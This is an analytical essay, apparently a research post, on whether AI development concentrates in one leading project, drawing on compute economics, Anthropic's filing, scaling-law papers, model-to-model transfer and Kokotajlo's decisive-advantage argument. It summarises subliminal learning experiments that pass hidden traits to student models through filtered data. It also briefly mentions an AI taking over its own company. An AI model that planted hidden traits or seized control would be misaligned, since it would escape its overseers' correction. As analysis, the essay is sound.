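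Anthropic's compute spending, which had been falling as a share of revenue, then rose from about 48 percent in the second quarter to about 58 percent in the third. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the first nine months of the year. That implies about $9.8 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and to a $2 billion charge for a donation-matching programme.

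In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Its operating result was still close to zero because it spent the rest on growth and better models. The Cournot model also predicts a result close to zero once as many firms have entered as the market can hold, but that seems not to be the cause here, because a firm in a crowded market would be unlikely to have such a high margin. OpenAI was much further from covering its costs in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on press reports of its audited accounts.

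AI data centres cost far more than any one developer's research. According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) spent $156.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026. Their quarterly spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release. If the trend continues, they will spend about $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

Developers can rent compute instead of paying up front to build it, but providers want long contracts. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that by 10 November, Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That $70.7 billion is slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic owes much of the total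 even if customer demand falls short, so in practice it is a fixed cost.

### Who is still at the frontier

In late May 2026, Epoch AI's index, the ECI, included considerably more developers than the one or two that costs like these might be expected to leave, counting only models that outsiders could test.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
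| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 9.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 |

At the recent rate of improvement of 14 points a year, four developers were within four months of the best score, and three more were within about eight months. The gaps among the top four were smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

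Several of these developers don't have to break even on AI, at least for now. Google and Meta can pay for it with advertising revenue, and investors have covered OpenAI's losses. The Cournot condition has to hold eventually, but people who expect a much larger market will fund a project for years before it does.

A follower's fixed cost *F* is also far lower than a leader's. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that went into GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. A developer that wants to set records needs a budget like Anthropic's, while one that can accept being some months behind may need a small fraction of that, especially if it can copy what the leaders have worked out. Fixed costs therefore restrict who can lead much more than who can follow, and the number of capable projects depends heavily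 on whether anyone will pay for second-best AI.

### When more hardware pays for itself

A developer with more hardware builds better AI, earns more from it, and uses the earnings to buy more hardware. A follower benefits from the same cycle, so the leader widens its lead only if its own cycle runs faster.

Let a developer's revenue be proportional to *H*^β, where *H* is the amount of hardware it has and β is the percentage by which revenue rises when hardware rises by 1 percent. If every developer reinvests the same share of its revenue, the percentage growth rate of its hardware is proportional to *H*^(β−1). When β is above one, the larger developer grows faster, and the ratio of its hardware to the smaller developer's keeps rising. The ratio falls when β is below one.

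Suppose a company's earnings are proportional to its hardware raised to the power β, and two companies spend all their earnings on more hardware. The leader starts with two units and the follower with one, and the follower earns enough to double its stock in a year. If β is 1.2, the leader earns 2.3 times as much as the follower and ends the year with 2.15 times the hardware. If β is 0.8, it earns 1.74 times as much and ends with 1.87 times the hardware. The absolute gap grows in both cases, from one unit to 2.3 or 1.7, which is one reason people can disagree about whether the leader is pulling away.

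β depends on customers as well as on engineering. Returns to hardware may diminish quite steeply in test scores, and β may still exceed one if people pay disproportionately for the best model. Pilz and colleagues give trading and litigation as examples, because a small edge over an opponent there can capture most of the value. For ordinary office work, a slightly worse and much cheaper model may do fine.

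Anthropic's accounts are compatible with compounding but don't demonstrate it. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio would have risen without any effect from hardware, because demand for AI was growing everywhere and Anthropic was getting more out of each chip. The company also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a surge in demand raises revenue from the same machines. In the third quarter the ratio fell to about $1.73, and each additional dollar of compute came with only about $1.26 of additional revenue. That would put β below one if hardware had grown as fast as spending. Hardware probably grew more slowly, given what Anthropic paid for short-notice capacity, so β may be higher than these figures suggest.

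A bigger complication is that the money passes through competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud alone. Close to half of OpenAI's spending in 2025 went to Microsoft. When Anthropic does well and orders more compute, part of the order pays for chips that Google keeps, and Google was just behind the leader in the table above. The loop therefore adds to the suppliers' hardware more reliably than to that of the developer with the best model.

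Outside capital, rather than profit, has funded much of the growth. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $132 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, a figure that thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the most striking in the filing. It expected another $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private placement, largely to pay for compute. The Associated Press reported that the company sold its shares for $83 each, above its announced range of $70 to $78. Outside capital lets a leader expand well ahead of its earnings, but it can do the same for a follower, since an investor who finds the leader too expensive can back the company in third place.

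Reinvestment can also fail. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its promised spending. If demand levelled off, contracts that extend a company's lead while revenue is growing would become a burden that more cautious rivals didn't have.

A shorter version of the loop needs no sales to customers. Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that if AI becomes good enough at research, a developer with more compute can run more automated researchers, which then find ways to get more from the same compute. RAND has formally modelled leads of this kind. thezvi reads this shorter loop as Anthropic's core business plan.

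### Who owns the chips

The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four mostly buy from Nvidia.

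OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three developers with the best scores, rent nearly all the compute they use. Google, the third, owns an enormous stock but must divide it among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together were probably using less than half.

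That leaves a lot of hardware outside the leading laboratories. A newcomer with money could rent enough of it to compete, though export controls would limit a Chinese one. But a leader with more money could rent it first, and expand far faster than factories can make new chips. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world total has grown, which fits an early stage of the reinvestment loop.

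A chip shortage would favour the leading developers. Epoch AI researchers estimate that the world's capacity to run models grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for the models' output grows about tenfold. If those rates persist, developers will have to outbid one another for existing chips, and whoever earns the most from each chip will win. The premium that Anthropic paid in the third quarter is probably an early sign of this.

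### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

All of this assumes that more hardware will keep making AI noticeably better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that it soon won't. The paper compares a leading developer, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold every year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

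They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Loss follows a scaling law:

*L* = *L*₀ + *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is effective compute, *L*₀ is a floor that no model can get below, and α is about 0.155. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor. If both developers start with compute *C*₀, the gap between them after *t* years is:

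*A* · *C*₀^(−α) · (3.9^(−α*t*) − 14^(−α*t*))

The second term shrinks faster, so the gap widens at first, but both terms approach zero, so it eventually closes. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, even though the leader by then spends more than 300,000 times as much. With the smaller α found in an earlier study of scaling, the curve has the same shape but peaks at about ten years.

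The result is mathematically correct, but the same equations can support a very different conclusion. The meek developer needs 1.93*t* years to reach the level that the leader reached in *t*. It reaches the leader's five-year level 4.7 years late, and the leader's ten-year level more than nine years late. The leader's time lead therefore grows while its capability lead, measured in loss, shrinks. If we ignore the floor and compare only the remaining errors, the meek model has about seven times as many after ten years. Whether that gap is narrow depends on the work, since a single mistake can ruin a long project.

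Gundlach and colleagues partly accept this. The leader's advantage lasts longer when they model tasks that need several correct answers in a row. They attribute the convergence to both models learning to predict the same human text, from which there is only so much to learn. They are unsure whether models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves would also converge, and note that in competitive games a player with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away. Frontier models now rely heavily on such training, so the paper's analysis fits the AI of 2022 better than that of 2026.

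Their own evidence was mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) had been quickly catching up with the best models at any price, which shows that good AI was becoming cheap to use. They had to use model size as a stand-in for the cost of building AI, and by that measure the gap appeared to be constant or even widening.

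Later data don't show the gap closing either. The highest ECI score rose faster after September 2024 than before, while the leading developers were spending much more. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about four months in the first part of 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. This isn't a clean test, because the ECI doesn't measure loss and the companies behind open-weight models have substantial computing budgets themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also concludes that more compute in initial training still improves models, although a growing share of the gains comes from later stages.

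Followers can't easily make up the difference by letting a weaker model generate more output before it answers. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance also levels off after a certain amount of output, and that models trained with more compute score higher at any given amount.

Forecasts of steep diminishing returns have failed before, though. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) once extrapolated that a billion-dollar version of a model would pass only about 80 percent of a set of tests, and a trillion-dollar version 90 percent. People had already beaten both figures by using existing models more inventively. This is a problem for both the view that returns to hardware will vanish and the view that hardware will decide everything.

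### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Pilz and colleagues start from the same trends but reach a different conclusion about who benefits. Falling costs have an *access effect*, meaning that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs also have a *performance effect*, meaning that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance.

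For example, three developers of different sizes might want the same new capability. As training gets cheaper, the largest developer reaches it first, then the medium-sized one, and finally an individual. Access spreads, but by the time the individual has the capability, the largest developer has a better one. Its lead grows if it also increases its budget faster than the others or keeps its efficiency gains to itself.

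Epoch AI's data show both effects. The access effect appears in DeepSeek-V3.2, which in December 2025 scored 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute. Two DeepSeek models from May and December 2025, which used almost the same amount of compute, show the performance effect. The score rose from 142.2 to 146.5 in six months, or about 8 points a year, while the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that somewhat more than half of the frontier's rate of improvement was possible without a larger training budget. Larger budgets and knowledge that DeepSeek lacked would account for the rest.

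The theory is less accurate about how far behind followers should be. At the 3.9-fold yearly gain in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute needs about 21 months to catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly caught up in six. The compute estimate for GPT-5 could be too high, or algorithms could be improving faster than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Most likely, though, Moonshot didn't have to discover everything for itself. Compute sets the length of the lead in a model where everyone trains from scratch, but in practice copying shortens it by a large factor.

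The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Pilz and colleagues say that a leader loses its advantage if performance hits a ceiling, as it did years ago for reading handwritten digits, and that steeply diminishing returns would have a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues in effect argue that predicting human text has such a ceiling. The main question is whether the most important work has one too. AI research, the activity most relevant to a takeoff, doesn't seem close to a point where doing it better stops being useful.

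### Do costs and hardware really not depend on speed?

Takeoff speed has no obvious effect on α, or on how many operations it takes to train a given model with a given method. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* models fixed costs and returns to hardware as depending on the kind of HLMI that people build, and not directly on takeoff speed. That is reasonable as a description of the engineering, but fast growth changes both *S* and *F*, and the number of firms depends on *S*/*F*.

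A faster takeoff should make the market larger, which on its own would make room for more developers. But the new revenue goes first to the developers that already have the best models, and they can use it to raise the cost of keeping up. Within a two-year period, Anthropic's revenue first grew faster than its compute costs and then, from mid-2026, grew more slowly. Nobody can say in advance whether the market or the cost of keeping up would grow faster in a faster takeoff.

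Speed also affects whether followers have a market. A project that is eight months behind with a tenth of the budget can survive today because its models are still good enough to sell. If eight months of progress separated an assistant from a system that outperforms every human researcher, few customers would want the older model. The follower's costs would be unchanged, but it might have lost its share of *S*.

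Hardware's effect on concentration depends on the speed of takeoff, because new capacity takes time to arrive. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in a six-month takeoff the outcome would depend on who controlled the existing chips. This would suit Google, which owns its chips, better than Anthropic, which would depend on suppliers to honour their contracts. One of Anthropic's largest deals, for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, allows either side to withdraw on 90 days' notice from early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. A takeoff lasting several years would allow many rounds of reinvestment, and returns to hardware would matter in the way Martin and Eth describe.

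## How easily improvements pass between AI systems

A leader with the best hardware would be even harder to catch if its improvements worked only in its own systems. If other systems can use them, as learned knowledge or code changes, then progress in one project helps all of them. This separates the countries in Yudkowsky's comparison, which import one another's knowledge, from early humans, whose genes never reached chimpanzees. He argues that early humans would not have pulled far ahead if their genes had also been spreading to other primates, however strongly each improvement in the brain helped bring about the next.

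A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the leader has *A* improvements and the follower has *B*. Each finds new ones in proportion to what it already has, at a rate *k*, and a fraction φ of them also work for the other project:

d*A*/d*t* = *k*(*A* + φ*B*)

d*B*/d*t* = *k*(*B* + φ*A*)

The relative gap, (*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B*), then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2φ*kt*). Suppose the leader starts with twice as many improvements as the follower, and *k* is 1 per year. After a year, the leader still has twice as many if no improvements transfer, but only about 1.28 times as many if half do. The model's assumptions favor followers, because the two projects never find the same thing and a project with twice the knowledge discovers only twice as much.

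### The dispute in 2008

In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody building a new AI bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but the program still had to do its own learning. He expected difficulty sharing knowledge even between AIs with identical source code. If two of them see an apple for the first time, and each forms its own concept and builds further ideas on it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages. They could start building a common language by looking at the same apple, but that takes work, and different designs would make it much harder. Cheap computing would also make trading knowledge less worthwhile, since an AI could relearn everything from the raw data.

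Yudkowsky thought code would be no easier to trade, because an AI can modify its own code far more easily than it can sell the modification to an AI written differently. General insights would be easier to share, but only AIs sophisticated enough to do AI research could use them, and by the time such AIs exist, a takeoff should already have begun. He conceded that translation problems were less likely to stop superintelligences from trading improvements in the long run, but his argument only requires the barrier to last until one project is well ahead of the others.

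Hanson thought the variety of designs mainly showed how young the field was. New technologies often come in many forms before people find out what works and settle on a standard, as when some early cars ran on steam. Firms then compete over small variations, and those that keep odd standards lose ground. Hanson also expected AI to need an enormous amount of content, which groups with shared standards could accumulate together. His favourite example was Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture.

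### How the predictions turned out

By 2023, AI research had converged on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions from that year. The review scores Hanson the winner on both learned knowledge and code. Developers could adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty, reuse one model's internal encodings for many other tasks, and merge two image generators by averaging their weights (their trained parameters). Improvements to the transformer's code would help with speech, language and images.

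Several readers who commented on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputed its score on learned knowledge. One thought two language models could learn from each other only by training on each other's outputs, because neither could use the other's internal representations. Another thought developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. A third suggested that there is little to gain by joining language models, because most of them learn from much the same text and so know much the same things.

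If so, the barrier Yudkowsky described is real but has mattered much less than he expected. Developers do train each new model on raw data, as he predicted, but followers can do this well too, because they can get similar text and train similar designs on it. Hanson was right that designs would converge, but they converged on something close to the approach he had called a fantasy.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. This and Hanson's argument persuaded him that a distributed takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". The concession weakened his case for a single winner only slightly, because that case rested mostly on the large returns he expected from AI improving itself, and less on designs being incompatible.

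### What transfers now, and on what conditions

| What passes | What the recipient needs | What the recipient gains |
|---|---|---|
| A published method | A similar design, plus researchers and compute to make it work | A better next model |
| Training data | Compute to learn from it | Knowledge, in its own model's representation |
| A stronger model's outputs | Access to that model and a training run | Some of the stronger model's skills |
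| Downloaded weights | Hardware to run them | A complete working copy |
| Merged weights | Models with a common starting point and early training | Skills from both, in one model |
| Agent tools, such as a browser or a code-testing system | A model that can follow instructions and write commands | New things its model can do |

Downloading a model's weights transfers the most at once, because the project gets everything in the model. The project can build on that model but can't easily add its knowledge to a different model of its own, so the download serves as a replacement. Agent tools are the easiest to move because they mostly exchange text with the model. A developer can connect the same tool to a different model without changing the internals of either.

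The routes also differ in speed. Copying weights may take hours, while learning from data or adopting a new method may take a whole training run. A faster takeoff would make the slower routes less useful, but it wouldn't change which designs are compatible.

Merging two models by averaging their weights looks like the most direct way to share knowledge between them, but it has the strictest condition because their internal units must match. A network's units have no fixed order. Two models may both tell cats from dogs, even though unit 1 responds to cats and unit 2 to dogs in one model and the reverse is true in the other. Averaging their weights makes each unit respond equally to cats and dogs, so the merged model can't tell them apart. Two models fine-tuned from the same original keep their units in the same places, so averaging their weights still works.

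A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cited research in which merging also worked for language models, but agreed that most pairs of large models couldn't be merged because they would need to share the same starting point. Merging can therefore help many small projects that build on the same open-weight model to pool their work. It would not let a developer merge its own model with a rival's that was trained separately from the beginning.

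### Knowledge that stays in the family

Some knowledge passes easily between related models but barely between unrelated ones. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student came to prefer owls too, an effect known as subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that, for numbers, the effect largely requires both models to start from the same base model.

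Feng and colleagues tested this limit with a teacher from Alibaba's Qwen model family that was instructed to love cats. They trained a Qwen student and a student from Meta's Llama family on the same million number sequences. After training, the Qwen student named cats as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 percent of answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

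Skills can pass between models by the same route and, unlike a liking for cats, could affect who leads in AI. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions. The students became better at counting letters than a control group, even though their training data included no counting questions.

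*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains why a shared starting point matters. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. That direction corresponds to cats in a model with the same internal layout, but may correspond to nothing in particular in an unrelated model. Steering a model called OLMo towards various traits made it better at predicting numbers that OLMo had written under the same influence, but worse at predicting Qwen's.

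Traits do not always pass reliably between models, even when the models share a starting point. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen student model a preference for wolves while its standard opening instructions were in place. The student mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of answers with those instructions but in 13 percent without them, not far above the 9 percent before training. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports essentially no effect in the Ministral model.

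Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect disappears if researchers retrain the whole model instead of a small add-on to it. Feng and colleagues found that the effect still occurs when the whole model is retrained, but needs far more data than with an add-on.

Preferences pass between model families much more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. In a related experiment, the teacher model answers everyday questions, researchers remove every answer that seems to reveal its preference, and student models from other families still pick it up. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that faint traces of meaning survive the filter. When the teacher favoured Catholicism, about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", and a stricter filter roughly halved the effect in one test. This result matters more for competition between developers than the one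 on numbers, because most useful knowledge can be put into words or code, and any developer's model can learn from those.

### Do unrelated models learn the same things?

The family barrier would matter less if all capable models ended up organising their knowledge in the same way. Huh and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as models grow, their representations (the lists of numbers they use to encode inputs) converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text.

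*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the evidence that models are growing more alike came from how researchers had measured similarity. Many similarity scores rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded and measured how high the scores still went. When they counted only similarity above that level, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared.

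What survived was agreement about which items are close to each other. Researchers find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and average the share that the two sets have in common over all *n* items:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*

Unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is about 1 percent for ten neighbours among 1,000 items.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers joined all the items with the shortest possible network of links, which captures the overall layout. More capable models agreed more on which links to include, but the agreement weakened sharply when the links also had to match in length. Models seem to be converging much more on which things are related than on how far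 apart they are.

Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.86 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.61. This suggests that the transformer design makes models alike from the start and that training then makes them less alike. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, rises with model size, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

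These findings fit Yudkowsky's apple example fairly well. Two models may both place apples near pears, yet each may encode "apple" in numbers the other can't use. The similarity in how they relate concepts should make it easier to train a translator between them, much as engineers already connect language models to image models. But somebody has to build the translator, and sending text is often simpler.

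### Ability and willingness

The φ in the model above is the share of improvements that would work in a rival's system multiplied by the share of those that reach the rival. If the first share is 90 percent and the second is 20 percent, φ is only 0.18. Chess programs advanced together because they were similar enough to use one another's algorithms and because their developers published the code.

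Convergence can also make developers less willing to share, because an improvement that would work in any system is worth more to a rival. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that AI research builds so easily on other research that many people worried about safety want all of it to happen in secret.

### What could undo the convergence

AI designs are alike today partly because people make them. Researchers read the same papers, use much the same software and take what they know to new employers. An AI that did the research might test thousands of changes against its developer's own data and chips, with no need to keep the result compatible with anyone else's. If it could also rewrite all the supporting software, an unusual design would take little extra work. After enough of these changes, a stolen or published improvement might be useless outside the system it came from, as Yudkowsky expected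 in 2008.

Training data could diverge as well. Followers can relearn much of what the leader's model knows because it comes from text they can also get. The more a model learns from private trial and error, or from its own work for customers, the less a follower can reconstruct.

Transfer inside a project would still be easy. Copies of a model start with identical weights, so an update that works in one works in all of them. Yudkowsky allowed for this exception in 2008, when he imagined closely related AIs built to trade knowledge among themselves. A leader with a million such copies would have something like Hanson's sharing economy to itself, and its rivals could not read what the copies exchanged.

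However, an AI that could invent a strange architecture could probably also adapt ideas between architectures. Yudkowsky thought growing sophistication would make sharing harder at first and easier later, and that the takeoff might happen in between. The order may well be different for language models, which could read and rewrite other people's code before they could run a research programme. A follower's AI might then need only a description of the leader's method to build its own version, so the main difficulty would be getting that description.

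## Whether a lead grows or shrinks when progress speeds up

Faster progress does not necessarily favour the leader, even though followers take time to copy what a leader has done. The best-known attempt to calculate the effect contained an error that its author later corrected.

### A gradual route to dominance

By 2019, many people who expected a gradual takeoff thought it ruled out a single dominant project. Christiano had predicted something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many projects would improve together, and no single one seemed likely to out-innovate the rest of the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's growth rates but gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain such an advantage.

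Kokotajlo argues from military history that faster progress shortens the lead needed for dominance. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He applied chess ratings to countries at war and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had a 400-point lead over the entire world of 1910, which would mean winning about 90 percent of the time. If so, a 30-year lead was enough for dominance at the pace of the industrial era. At 10 times that pace, a lead of three years should be enough, and at 100 times, about four months. Leads of these lengths are fairly common in technology.

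A project could build such a lead without discovering more than everyone else combined. Suppose every project can use 900 published ideas, the leader has 50 private ideas, and ten rivals have 10 private ideas each. The rivals have twice as many private ideas in total, but each can use only 910 ideas, while the leader can use 950.

The leader also has to keep its ideas private for long enough. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only a little more frequent during a takeoff, because the same sorts of people would still work in the same sorts of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but it would have had to keep its secrets for decades, and an entire economy leaks more than a single company.

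In Kokotajlo's example, the leader starts a year ahead, but leaks cut the lead to six months. He says those six months would equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. With a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, they would equal only 5 to 50 years, so at the slower end the lead would be well short of the 30 years the leader needs.

### Counting ideas instead of years

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of the argument because he had confused a capability lead, counted here in ideas, with a time lead.

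Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead and each project gains 100 ideas a year, so the follower is three years behind. If both speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the follower needs only 0.3 years to gain the same 300 ideas. The leader has lost nine tenths of its time lead, without any leaks or special catch-up strategy by the follower. A project that is three years ahead today therefore can't count on being three years ahead in the middle of a takeoff, although the original argument assumed it could.

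The lead needed for dominance, measured in years, also shrinks. If dominance used to take a 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year and now takes a three-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year, the lead needed is still 3,000 ideas.

| Ideas gained per year | A 300-idea lead lasts | A 3,000-idea lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years |

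In every row, a leader with 300 private ideas has a tenth of what it needs for dominance. A change of pace doesn't in itself move the leader closer to dominance or further from it. The leader gets closer only if its stock of private ideas grows.

Kokotajlo's review still defined dominance by a time lead, and assumed that the required lead shrinks as progress speeds up. A reader asked whether it would be simpler to define dominance by a lead in ideas. Kokotajlo answered that it might, called his model "a bit janky", and said that historical data showing the required time lead shrinking in proportion to the speedup in ideas would strongly support the simpler version.

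Ideas differ in what they are useful for. Another reader pointed out that the easy discoveries in any field come first, so projects that start in different places may advance quickly in different directions. A project could then have a modest lead in everything or an overwhelming lead in a single ability. 300 ideas about hacking might be more useful for taking over the world than 3,000 ideas about everything else.

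### If everyone hoards, or almost nobody does

Suppose that every project keeps all its discoveries to itself and makes new ones in proportion to what it already has. If a leader has 1,200 ideas and a follower has 1,000, the gap between them grows from 200 to 400 by the time both have doubled their stock. But the follower is still the same amount of time behind. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they remain three seconds apart.

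The time lead stays constant under any law of growth, as long as both projects follow the same path and neither affects the other. The original argument still holds in this case, because a project that is three years ahead stays three years ahead while the lead needed for dominance falls from 30 years to three.

Real projects learn a lot from published work. Suppose that 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from public ideas. If it gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 are available to everyone and 100 are its own. Even if the follower makes no private discoveries, a lead of 300 ideas grows only to 400 in a year. The follower, which gains 900 ideas a year, is then about five months behind, compared with three years before the speed-up. In Kokotajlo's analogy, a strong wind is now pushing both cars.

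At that rate, the leader needs 27 years to get from 300 private ideas to 3,000. If it makes 30 percent of its progress privately, it needs nine years. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. His guess overestimates the company's chances at 1,000 ideas a year, but at 10,000 the company would need only about 11 months to make the same gain. The leader's chance of dominance depends on how much progress happens during the whole takeoff and how much of it the leader keeps private.

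Secrets also expire. A project's stock of private ideas settles at the number it finds each year multiplied by the average number of years that each one stays private. With 30 private finds a year that last two years each, the stock is 60. Now let research run a hundred times faster:

| | Private finds per year | Each stays private for | Private stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 30 | 2 years | 60 |
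| Research and leaks both speed up | 3,000 | about a week | 60 |
| Only research speeds up | 3,000 | 2 years | 6,000 |

In the last row, the leader passes 3,000 ideas in well under two years. In the middle row, research is just as fast, but the leader gains nothing. The difference comes from the uneven acceleration that Martin and Eth think could link takeoff speed to concentration. When a reader of the review raised the same possibility, Kokotajlo agreed that leaks would probably lag behind research. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of time leads, but he still thought dominance was probably more likely in this transition than in earlier ones.

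Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead of the others and win a war, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company that took over the US government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", not one that went to war with the United States. He thought the company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first.

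### Can extreme speed produce one winner by itself?

Yudkowsky thinks that if the returns to improving AI are extreme enough, one project will win almost regardless of how open the field is or how many others are competing. Kokotajlo's example of two cars, in which acceleration leaves the time lead unchanged, doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a constant time lead can turn into an enormous capability lead.

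Under the hyperbolic growth that a strong intelligence explosion would bring, a fixed lead in time becomes a widening gap in capability. Suppose the leader's capability first doubles after a year and its curve goes to infinity at two years, and a follower starts on the same curve three months later. The leader is 14 percent ahead when the follower starts. At month 21, the leader has reached 8 times its starting level and the follower 4 times. About three weeks before the two-year limit, the figures are 32 and 6.4, and a day before it the leader is about ninety times as capable as the follower. Even a seven-day lead would be an eightfold gap by then.

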